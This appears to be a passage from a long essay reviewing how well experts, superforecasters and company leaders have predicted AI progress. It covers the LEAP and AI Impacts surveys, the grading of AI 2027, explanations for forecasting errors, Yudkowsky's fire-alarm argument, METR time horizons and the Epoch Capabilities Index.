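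For one of its best-known results, LEAP asked panellists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and estimate what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose this scenario. The Institute at first presented this figure as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and people took it that way.

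Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 20% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. The Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report. An update to *Introducing LEAP* states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that events most closely match the rapid scenario.

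Critics also thought the slow scenario, which was the slowest option, assumed too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes. That is a fair reading of the question, but the descriptions could still have influenced what panellists considered normal progress. The problem does not affect the forecasts of benchmark scores, which use plain numbers.

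### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

A rough calculation shows how unexpected this was. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 gave even odds of success within 30 years and thought success equally likely in every year. The chance of success within the first 21 months would then be

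1 − 0.5^(1.75 / 30) ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

A second Millennium Prize problem followed in November, when Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody tries to predict.

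Forecasters who paid closer attention to AI did better, though few expected success so soon. In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had thought that answering hard questions with known answers might be a long way from having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

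The surveyed researchers also got the order wrong. They expected AI to solve a famous open problem in 2054, 12 years after HLMI, when machines could do every human task better and more cheaply. These forecasts are consistent, because people had failed to solve such problems too, but they imply that the researchers thought solving one was harder than all ordinary work put together. AI solved two while it was still unable to do many ordinary jobs. If abilities do not arrive in the order people expect, early success at one of the hardest tasks is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do the last one. The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence that researchers underestimated AI at mathematics, but much weaker evidence that their date for HLMI is too late.

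### Forecasts that were too early

Company leaders, by contrast, have often predicted advances too early. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Elon Musk said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists three more failed predictions. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Leading scientists can also be too early when they predict AI's effect on a profession. The site marks as wrong a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

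This list is a poor guide to how often leaders are wrong, because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and has resolved only five. Todd thinks the leaders' recent errors were small, and that a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Musk's forecasts about cars would still have been wrong with that adjustment.

The forecast with the most detailed grading is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the scenario's team, finds that his 2021 essay about the next five years was mostly right.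 Two of its errors were dates that were too late. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress overall had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change that the scenario put a year away would take about 18 months. The figure depends on how the results are combined. They first averaged within each category of prediction, and a plain average over all predictions would have given 75%.

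Individual predictions missed in both directions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario expected 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario had it. OpenAI's revenue, on the other hand, was about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Coding time horizons were almost exactly on the path that the authors' model implied, but well behind a chart they had published, which contained an error. By August 2026 newer data had raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A scenario that many people dismissed as wild was therefore too fast, but by much less than the LEAP experts were too slow on FrontierMath or the programming test. (The authors graded their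 own work, though they published all the predictions and results in a spreadsheet.)

The same authors have changed their minds repeatedly. They track the "automated coder", defined as when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January 2026 that they had postponed fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo's own date was then late 2029. By spring he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and his August forecast was November 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland's August forecast was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

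In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised even this group. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Under the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which was less than three months old, the chance of this was below 4%. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also publishes forecasts, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate is uncertain, although Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce it.

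Computing power is a clearer case of forecasters expecting too much. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. For each question, the site produced a range of possible values with probabilities attached. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Over all 69, the true values were spread evenly over the forecast ranges, as they should be if the forecasters had no bias. Prieto (2023) separated the questions by type in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers had grown more slowly. Economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly below the forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance.

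Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto doubts that much can be learned about AI from them. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so the tournament cannot show whether forecasters kept overestimating computing power during the investment boom that followed. A 2021 analysis of 64 earlier Metaculus questions found weak signs that forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI therefore mainly concerns benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue, and most of it comes from the years since 2022.

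Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now. They may understand the economy better than they understand AI, or they may have been lucky, since a forecast of no large effect is correct every year until one occurs.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI now differ by more than twenty years. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that several forecasters gave much earlier dates in November, including the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

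| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
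| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

Forecasts differ partly because they date different milestones. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower task than replacing every office worker, and Zvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who argue about timelines are often dating different events. Playtech.ro reports that in the October 2026 poll, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it within three to five. Together, two-thirds put AGI at 2031 or earlier under that poll's less demanding definition, yet 52.4% of the same group thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

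Even so, different milestones cannot explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks should be at least as hard to build as LEAP's version of AGI, which has to beat the 90th-percentile professional at office work. The median LEAP expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it does. Multiplying the two gives

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20,

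or about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% to the harder milestone 11 years earlier. By the same arithmetic, the LEAP experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, so their date with even odds is some years after the 2050 that people quote. These figures are approximate, because the panel might agree that AGI exists only some time after it arrives.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference. LEAP's survey ended on 11 May 2026, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem and almost six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel might name an earlier date today. But its members' views had changed slowly until then. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average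 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The rest of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues mostly extend recent trends inside AI companies. If progress continues at the recent rate, they expect AI to replace the best researchers by about the end of 2027. If the productivity gains that company staff report keep growing as they have, the date is mid-2028. When they add the further speed-up from AI doing more of the research, their model gives February 2027. For all these dates, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development, an assumption the LEAP question did not include. They expect the other milestones to follow quickly after the first, which is why their two dates are so close together. Someone who expects chip shortages, a need for new ideas or slow experiments to hold back progress would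 put the two dates decades apart.

Zvi, who was less surprised by METR's report than most people, thinks there is somewhat less than an even chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. Lifland expected it around 2030 before the report and now expects it in 2027. These are the first forecasts of AI at the level of top researchers that can soon be checked. By the end of 2028, it should be clear whether the forecasters with the earliest dates were about right or had repeated Simon's mistake.

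## Why might the people closest to AI research misjudge its pace?

Researchers and other writers have proposed several reasons why the people who build AI may misjudge its progress, and most of these imply that experts expect too little. But since 2022, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated AI by more than the experts have, and a bias that affects only researchers cannot explain why outsiders did worse.

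### Judging all of AI from one subfield

AI research has many subfields, such as speech recognition, robotics and planning, and most researchers know one or two of them well. Someone who has watched robot hands improve slowly for twenty years may expect the rest of AI to move at the same speed.

The economist Robin Hanson based a forecast on this kind of local knowledge. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes attending a 2012 conference on probability methods in AI, a subject he had worked on until 1993. He guessed that over the previous twenty years the area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true, and 7.9% described something important in the video.

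A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field gave similar estimates, and Hanson went on asking researchers he met until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, including these:

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
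| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | Past human level from the start | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

The forecast comes from a single division. If twenty years covered 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes

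20 / 0.10 = 200 years,

and if they covered 5%, it takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Twenty of those years had already passed. The division assumes that every later period of twenty years covers as much ground as the first. If each period instead covered twice as much as the one before, a field that started with 5% would reach 15% after forty years, 35% after sixty and 75% after eighty, and would finish after about 88 years.

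The first people Hanson asked had noticed no acceleration, which gave him some support for a constant pace. But four people asked later, all in 2014 or after, had noticed one. Three of them said it had happened only in the few years before they were asked, when neural networks were becoming the dominant approach in AI.

The forecast also leaves out the growth of computing power. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates that the median answer put human-level AI 372 years after 2020. If computing power doubled every two years for that long, it would double 186 times, and AI researchers would have about 10^56 times as much. Matching a human brain seems very unlikely to take that much. More likely, the last few per cent of the distance to human-level AI take far fewer doublings than the first few did. The long forecast could still be right if something other than computing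 power limits AI progress, or if chips soon stop improving, though in the second case past progress would no longer be a guide to the future rate.

AI Impacts applied Hanson's method to its own 2016 survey, which had 107 usable answers, and got 36 years instead of 372. Answers from people with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those from the eight people with at least twenty years implied 142. The veterans may have averaged in slow years that newcomers never saw, or newcomers may overrate the work they have taken part in. Answers from people who named machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, and those from people who named a narrow subfield implied 44, even though the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do. This modest gap of 12 years is the most direct evidence that specialists see slower progress.

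Hanson's sample was also informal, and Open Philanthropy cites it as an example of a survey with no objective criteria for whom to ask. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, adds that Hanson asked his question in conversation and may have swayed people towards his own opinion. She also suggests that some of them expected steady exponential growth but did not think of it as "acceleration". Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* raises a problem with any such percentage. As AI masters more tasks, researchers find that human-level ability includes more than they had thought, so their estimate of the total distance keeps growing.

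The forecast for language has clearly failed. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied that AI would reach human-level language ability around 2093, but language models were writing passable essays within ten years. Hanson had asked about subfields as people defined them twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick areas that had since done well. The rule was sensible, but it also left out the new general method that was about to improve many subfields at once.

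### Decades on computers of the same speed

Researchers may also have formed their expectations of AI on machines whose speed hardly changed. Moravec (1998) writes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available. Later, as money became tighter and more groups took up AI research, they used improvements in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1970s they worked on the PDP-10, which provided just under 1 MIPS. By the mid-1980s a workstation of about the same speed cost $10,000, and by 1990 a personal computer of that speed cost $1,000.

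Many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and suggested a few centuries instead. Moravec thought this was because they had spent entire careers working with limited computers and had mistaken the computers' limits for limits of their field.

His best evidence is that AI programs improved when they had faster computers. Computer companies donated time on their best machines to chess programs, which went from playing terribly to beating the world champion. After 1990 the power available to other AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. In 1996 one of them ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

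Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that chess, vision and speech were poor tests. Many AI researchers had avoided them because those subjects required fast computers, and had chosen problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge. Faster machines might not help with those problems. He also asked whether, if computing power set the pace of progress, it would be best to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

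Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the speed that a dollar buys doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Their computers must become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings, so the hardware is ready in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on their computers, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, so he accepted that computing power was not the only limit. Language models suggest that both men were partly right. Programs did lack knowledge, and they acquired it by processing huge amounts of text, which took enormous computing power.

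The long hardware plateau explains researchers' slow results better than it explains their opinions. Hanson's respondents in 2012 still reported slow, steady progress over the previous twenty years, a period that began after the plateau had ended. Slow hardware also did not always make people pessimistic. Moravec recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. When Moravec estimated in the 1970s that human-level AI would take about a million times more computing power, others thought this horribly pessimistic. People who believe they already have the hardware can expect success soon, as several of the field's founders did.

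### Straight-line guesses about exponential growth

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argues that people in general expect the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He calls the experts' version of this mistake "scientist's pessimism", in which researchers get so absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem that they forget how much better their tools will become.

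One of his examples is the human genome. In 1990 some biochemists doubted a plan to read all of it in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth. At a constant speed the job would have taken 10,000 years, and even with the improvements they could foresee, they thought it would take at least a century. If the amount read each year doubles, the share finished after n years is

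(2^n − 1) / 10,000,

which reaches 1 after a little over 13 years. The project announced its completion in 2003.

Psychologists have produced the same error in experiments. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. AI researchers use logarithmic charts all the time, so they may do better than these volunteers.

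Even so, people who follow AI closely can make this mistake, as Todd did when he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a smaller step than one from 10% to 20%.

The two steps, from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20%, are about the same size because test scores tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as they approach 100%. The pattern is easier to see in the odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The first step raises the odds from 0.020 (2/98) to 0.042, and the second raises them from 0.111 to 0.25, so both roughly double the odds. Suppose that scores on a new test start at 2% and the odds double every three months.

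| Months | Score | Forecast that adds two points every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 8% | 6% |
| 12 | 25% | 10% |
| 18 | 57% | 14% |
| 24 | 84% | 18% |
| 30 | 95% | 22% |

After six months the straight-line forecast is only two points too low. After two years it is 66 points too low, although the odds have grown at the same rate throughout. Someone who doubled the score itself every three months would make the opposite mistake and predict 128% after 18 months. On FrontierMath, the score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, which means the odds doubled about four and a half times in nine months. But a forecaster has to guess the doubling time from a few early scores, and it may change.

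People can also see exponential growth where there is none, or expect too much from it. Kurzweil himself cites internet share prices in the late 1990s. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil told him it would take five to ten years, but it did not happen in that time. Chollet notes in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific papers, patents and computing power have all grown exponentially, but he does not think that real understanding of the world has kept up.

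Kurzweil's general law of acceleration has much weaker support than a measured trend in a particular test. But linear intuition, the expectation that progress will continue at a steady rate, fits the recent forecasts better than the other explanations do, because superforecasters and the public are as likely to have it as researchers are.

### Attachment to hand-built methods

Many AI researchers spent years writing human knowledge into their programs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that this approach helps at first but eventually stops working. General methods that can use more and more computing power, mainly search and learning, then overtake it. A researcher attached to the older approach might see it stall and conclude that the whole field has stalled.

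Chess is one of Sutton's examples. He writes that many computer-chess researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game were dismayed when a machine based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov. That machine, Deep Blue, examined 200 million positions a second and looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, according to Moravec. Its designers did not try to make it form strategies as a person would. In Sutton's account, Go followed a similar path about twenty years later.

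However, Deep Blue did contain a good deal of human knowledge. It had a large database of openings and endgames, and grandmasters had helped tune how it scored positions. Moravec attributes chess programs' forty years of improvement to a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could explore.

Attachment to a method can also make people too optimistic. Simon and Newell trusted hand-written reasoning programs and expected success within ten years. Moravec thought they and McCarthy were mistaken to copy only the conscious surface of human thought.

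Learning methods have had the same effect. After about 2013, much of the field, including OpenAI, trained programs to play video games. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now considers this a misstep (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). His own project at OpenAI was a program that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He thinks it came far too early, because such a program has to be built on a language model and none was available then.

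### Familiarity with each step

People who know how a technology developed may fail to notice when it has become something new. Isshiki (一色), editor-in-chief of the Japanese technology publication Deep Insider, admitted in January 2026 to having made this mistake with ChatGPT. Isshiki had followed deep learning for years and at first thought people were making too much fuss about an extension of existing technology, but soon realised it had been a major turning point.

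Moravec noticed something similar in 1997. Deep Blue's builders said that it had only databases, scoring rules and speed, not intelligence, while Kasparov sensed an "alien intelligence" when he played against it. Moravec predicted that the engineers who know advanced robots best will be the last to admit that the robots have real minds. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its builders had good reason to be unimpressed.

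Between October and December 2025, Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In his October interview with Patel, he said that they "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. He was thinking of an agent that a company could employ like an intern. Existing agents could not remember what people told them or use a computer well, though he found some impressive and used them daily. When Patel asked why a decade, he cited his intuition and about 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out.

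On 26 December, Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the tools that had appeared over the past year (reproduced in Weichart, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*). He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November but left about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He later wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

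Karpathy knew these tools as well as almost anyone, yet he did not foresee a change that was two months away. His experience did help him recognise the change early when it came, which is the opposite of what happened to Isshiki. In January Karpathy guessed that at least a tenth of engineers were going through the same thing, while only a few per cent of the public were aware of it.

His change of view was also limited to writing code, which is only part of the work he had wanted an agent to do in October. Even in coding, the agents still built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reviewed this and other evidence that AI was speeding up, and found it less decisive than it first appeared, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. His review came before METR's report on the faster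 pace at Anthropic.

### Reputation and caution

Scientists learn to be sceptical and to avoid speculating far beyond their current work. Kurzweil thinks this caution may have been satisfactory when a generation of technology lasted longer than a human generation, but no longer serves society well. AI researchers have an extra reason to be careful, since inflated promises have damaged their field before.

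There is little direct evidence that concern for their reputations makes researchers' forecasts too late. Researchers who feared for their reputations would presumably name later dates in public than in surveys, but in AI Impacts' collection of older predictions, the public dates were earlier. Caution may instead keep people who expect AGI late from publishing a date at all, which would make researchers as a group look more optimistic than they are.

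### Reasons insiders might expect too much

Staff at the leading AI companies seem to be among the most optimistic about the pace of AI research, as the survey of Anthropic's employees suggests, and the AGI researchers in Armstrong's data expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. If being close to the research made people underestimate its pace, company staff should be the most pessimistic. Company researchers are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, so part of the apparent bias among experts may come from which experts were surveyed.

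Company staff may be optimistic because they have seen unreleased models, or because promising AGI soon helps their company raise money and recruit people. In October 2025, Karpathy warned that many companies were exaggerating what agents could do (Fortune, 2025), but two months later he was leaving most of his own programming to agents. By Todd's scoring, anyone who dismissed company leaders' recent forecasts because the leaders had a motive to exaggerate would have been further from the truth than the leaders were.

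Experts may also have no consistent bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' forecasts of specific milestones and found that six were too early and six too late. That count predates AI's recent successes in mathematics, where nearly all the errors were in the same direction.

Skill at research may not help with forecasting. MIRI points out that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but technological development is messier. Astronomers know the laws that govern eclipses and have seen many of them, while nobody has yet seen AGI developed. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to the earlier literature, notes that research on forecasting finds experts characteristically bad at this kind of task. But a lack of skill alone should produce errors in both directions, and most forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022 have been too low.

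Forecasters can at least learn from questions that resolve quickly. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected the mistakes behind his early forecasts, and his later ones were more accurate.

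## Would there be clear signs before machine intelligence arrives?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event will make the approach of AGI obvious before it arrives. He expected some evidence, but thought it would be open to dispute, like smoke coming from under a door, so anyone who acted on it would risk looking foolish.

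### The smoke-filled room

The essay opens with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three groups out of eight. If the three had acted independently, the chance of at least one report would have been

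1 − 0.25^3 = 0.98, or 98%.

When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure and tries to look calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

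Katja Grace disputed this psychology in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubts that alarms work mainly by making fear respectable, and she does not think people need a single alarm before they act on a danger. The students' explanations give her first point some support. Those who stayed put told Latané and Darley that they had decided there was no fire. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. If they believed this, they needed better evidence more than permission to be afraid, although they may have been making excuses afterwards. Schools and offices also drill people to leave when an alarm sounds, which should work even on someone alone.

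Climate change is an example of Grace's second point. Concern about it grew over decades as measurements accumulated, and no single event settled the matter. But the response was slow, and Yudkowsky worries that a slow response to AGI would come too late.

### Flight and nuclear energy

Yudkowsky's next premise is that a technology can seem decades away to the people building it until shortly before it works. His examples are flight and nuclear energy, and the historical record mostly supports them.

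By his own account to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur made the forecast after a disappointing season of glider tests, and the only evidence for it is his own memory seven years later.

*The Times* reported in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The first controlled chain reaction followed in December 1942. Rutherford was discussing the method he knew, bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right that it wasted energy. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, read the report and thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards.

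According to the essay, Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was "90%" sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This agrees with Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi told the physicist Isidor Rabi that the chance of a chain reaction was ten per cent. At the time nobody had established whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Within weeks Fermi and Szilard were running experiments that showed it does, and Fermi changed his mind. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later estimated that usable nuclear energy was fifty years away, but he admits he did not keep the source, so this claim should not count as evidence.

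All these examples come from technologies that succeeded. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but they had not by 1975. Simon's forecasts for AI were also too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the answer really was fifty years. He claims only that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

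Testing that claim requires knowing how often experts call a technology remote when it is near and when it is far off. Suppose they do so 90% of the time when it is decades away and 60% of the time when it is less than five years away. Hearing them say "remote" should then multiply the odds that it is near by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, so their opinion would be weak evidence that it is far off. Three famous cases are far too few to estimate these percentages.

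Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why the apparent difficulty of a task is a poor guide to when AI will manage it. Like Kurzweil, he thinks researchers judge a task by today's tools. The date also depends on the people who know most, while everyone else judges from average knowledge. He also doubts that confident sceptics have worked out what they expect. At a conference he asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other suggested scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Programs reached about 90% in 2019, so the second forecast seems to have held narrowly.

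The essay predicted that sceptics would keep pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, but researchers still disagree about how close AGI is. Several more recent signs have not settled the disagreement either.

### METR's time horizons

METR's chart of time horizons has attracted the most attention of any sign. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for hints that the boom is speeding up or fading.

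Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant skills on software and machine-learning tasks, the shortest of which take about a second and the longest about eight hours or more. AI models then tried the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the odds are even on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task. This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

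In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argued that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and seldom involve limited resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. *How to game the METR plot* adds that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity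 and machine learning. AI companies train their models on these kinds of work, so a little extra training could raise the horizon considerably.

These problems affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger programmers tended to take on the harder tasks, but this has not been tested because METR has not published the data.

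The choice of tasks matters as well. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. New tasks are also becoming very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The closer AI comes to doing weeks of work alone, the harder it is to keep this sign up to date.

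### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. No model has to take every test, because tests that models share link the rest. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

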